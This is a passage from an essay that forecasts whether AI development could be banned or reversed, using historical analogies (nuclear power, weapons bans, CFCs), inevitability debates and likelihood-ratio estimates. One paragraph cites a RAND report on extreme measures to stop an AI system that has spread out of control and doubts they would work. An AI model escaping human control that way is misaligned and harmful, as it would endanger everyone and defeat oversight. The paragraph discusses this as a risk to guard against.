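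Critics replied that AI pays off much sooner than a reactor. A company can train and release a model within a year and may recover the cost a few years later, so officials who block AI give up benefits that voters can already see. They also said Heninger's examples left out bans that had failed, often because people could make the banned product cheaply and in secret. Heninger answered in 2023 that governments expected AI to be useful but not to transform their economies, so they might give it up as they had other useful technologies. This answer becomes less convincing as AI earns more money.

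American utilities stopped ordering new nuclear reactors but kept running most of those they had. If AI followed the same path, companies would stop building more powerful models, but people would keep using the existing ones.

Maas thinks people underrate how often restraint has happened, but was less hopeful than Heninger about AI. Many of the projects that a government or company gave up had taken a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing useful to sell along the way. Often a single institution controlled the project, or the public disliked it. In 2022 Maas found these features weak or absent in AI, and thought AI also lacked many of the features that had helped countries agree to ban weapons. The most important difference seems to be that an AI company can earn money by selling one model while it trains the next, whereas the developers of a nuclear-powered bomber had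 nothing to sell until it was finished.

### Whether AI is inevitable

Some people reject such comparisons because they think bans can only delay a technology. Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers slow the water but don't change its destination. Erdil and Besiroglu helped to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have an interest in expecting bans to fail. Barnett's institute likewise has an interest in warning that time is short.

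Mechanize's best evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. This is a good reason to doubt that stopping one company would stop AI, but it is much weaker evidence that a technology will stay in use. Other chemists would surely have discovered CFCs if the first had not, yet governments still removed them from refrigerators.

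In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, rejects the claim that people have no control over technology and argues that they can speed up some technologies relative to others. His view is partly compatible with Mechanize's. Even if every technology arrived eventually, a 30-year delay would matter a great deal to the people who lived through it and would leave time to develop safeguards first.

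Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that technical expertise cannot settle whether AI will transform society. Anyone certain that it will must assume that machines can be intelligent, that long-run history is a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. As an example of how badly such extrapolations can fail, they cite Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential predictions, who forecast in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%. It has since reached about 92% in the United States. Because Modis predicted too little growth, his error is a reason to distrust confident extrapolations in general, not only those of AI enthusiasts.

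They also warned that a belief that human-level AI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. If every company and government assumes that its rivals will build it, each has a reason to build it first. A mistaken fear that Germany would get the atomic bomb first influenced the American bomb programme in the same way. More doubt might therefore reduce the pressure to compete, but only if the advantage of having AI is imagined. A software company whose competitors write better programs with AI will feel the pressure whatever it believes about the long-term future.

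### Why a partial success may not be enough

Every nuclear reactor that closes reduces the problem of nuclear waste, because half as many reactors produce about half as much waste. AI Impacts points out that AI may be different. If a single powerful system could endanger everyone, stopping most developers, as countries have stopped most plans for nuclear power stations, might still leave the world in serious danger.

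How much a partial success achieves depends on how dangerous each project is. Suppose that 20 developers could each build a powerful system, and that each has a chance p of causing a global catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe among N developers is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose an agreement stops 18 of the 20. If p is 1%, the total risk falls from 18% to 2%, almost in proportion to the number of developers. If p is 10%, it falls from 88% to 19%, which is a big improvement but still far more than most people would accept. If p is 50%, it falls only from almost 100% to 75%. These numbers are invented, and real developers' risks are not independent, since developers copy each other's methods and safeguards.

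A single failure might also be impossible to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme ways to stop an AI system that had spread out of control, such as shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. He thinks even these might not work, partly because some data centres are shielded.

An agreement to prevent AI systems that could cause a worldwide disaster may have to cover nearly everyone, but a ban on one harmful use can be worth having even if it works only partly. If a city bans facial recognition and half its police officers obey, people there are still less exposed to it than before.

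### Adjusting the historical rates

A historical rate can serve as a starting point, which a forecaster then adjusts for the ways in which AI differs from the earlier cases. One way to do this uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A likelihood ratio measures how much more common a feature was among technologies that people gave up or restricted than among those they kept. The forecaster multiplies:

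new odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

A ratio above 1 raises the odds of reversal, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The probability of reversal equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

One ratio comes from actual cases, the weapons bans. Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 23 held and 18 failed, if New START and the Tokugawa gun controls count as failures. The starting odds of success are therefore 23/18, or 1.28. The weapon was already widespread in 5 of the 23 successes (22%) and 11 of the 18 failures (61%), so the ratio for "already widespread" is 0.22/0.61, or about 0.36. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.45, or a 31% chance of success, which matches the direct count for widespread weapons (5 of 16).

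No comparable counts exist for the features of AI, so the ratios below are guesses. Each ratio has a low and a high value, and the last column shows the chance of reversal using all the low values and then all the high values.

| What people would give up | Starting rate | Features, with low and high ratios | Adjusted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common use of AI, if governments try to ban it | 31% (bans on widespread weapons) | People can do the job another way (1.5 to 3); use is hard to detect (0.3 to 0.8) | 17% to 52% |
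| Most use of AI in one country | 8% (political exits from nuclear power) | AI is harder to replace than reactors (0.2 to 0.5); users can turn to foreign services or copied models (0.3 to 0.8) | 0.5% to 3.5% |
| Training of more powerful models worldwide, if the leading powers try to stop it | 31% (bans on widespread weapons) | Few firms make the chips (1.5 to 4); rivals gain by cheating (0.2 to 0.7); training needs fewer chips each year (0.3 to 0.9) | 4% to 53% |
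| All AI, worldwide | 3.8% (general-purpose technologies) | Users do not yet depend on it heavily (1 to 3); anyone can copy a finished model (0.2 to 0.7) | 0.8% to 7.7% |

For all AI, the starting rate is 3.8%, or 1 in 26, which gives odds of 1/25, or 0.04. The high ratios change the odds to 0.04 × 3 × 0.7 = 0.084, which is a chance of 7.7%. The row leaves out AI's lack of close substitutes and its value to rivals because most of the 24 general-purpose technologies shared both features, so including them would count the same evidence twice.

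Features can also overlap. People in a country without AI would turn to foreign services mainly because they had nothing as good at home. If that were the only reason, the second ratio in that row would be redundant, and removing it would raise the low estimate from 0.5% to 1.8%.

The starting rates are uncertain too. The rate for all AI could plausibly be as high as 11.7%, which would give 22% with the high ratios. For training, 31% may be too high, because the closest precedents are limits that leading powers placed on their own navies and long-range nuclear missiles, and those limits lapsed. Starting from 10% instead would give a range of 1% to 22%.

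The estimates for one use and for training also assume that governments try to reverse them. If the chance that the leading powers would try to stop training were only one in five, the estimate for training would fall from 4%–53% to 0.8%–11%.

The estimate for training is by far the most sensitive to assumptions about the technology. With middling ratios of 2.5 for the small number of chip makers and 0.4 for the gains from cheating, the chance that a ban holds is 12% if the ratio for falling chip requirements is 0.3 and 29% if it is 0.9. Better evidence on how quickly those requirements would fall under a research ban could therefore change the forecast more than another historical case or two.
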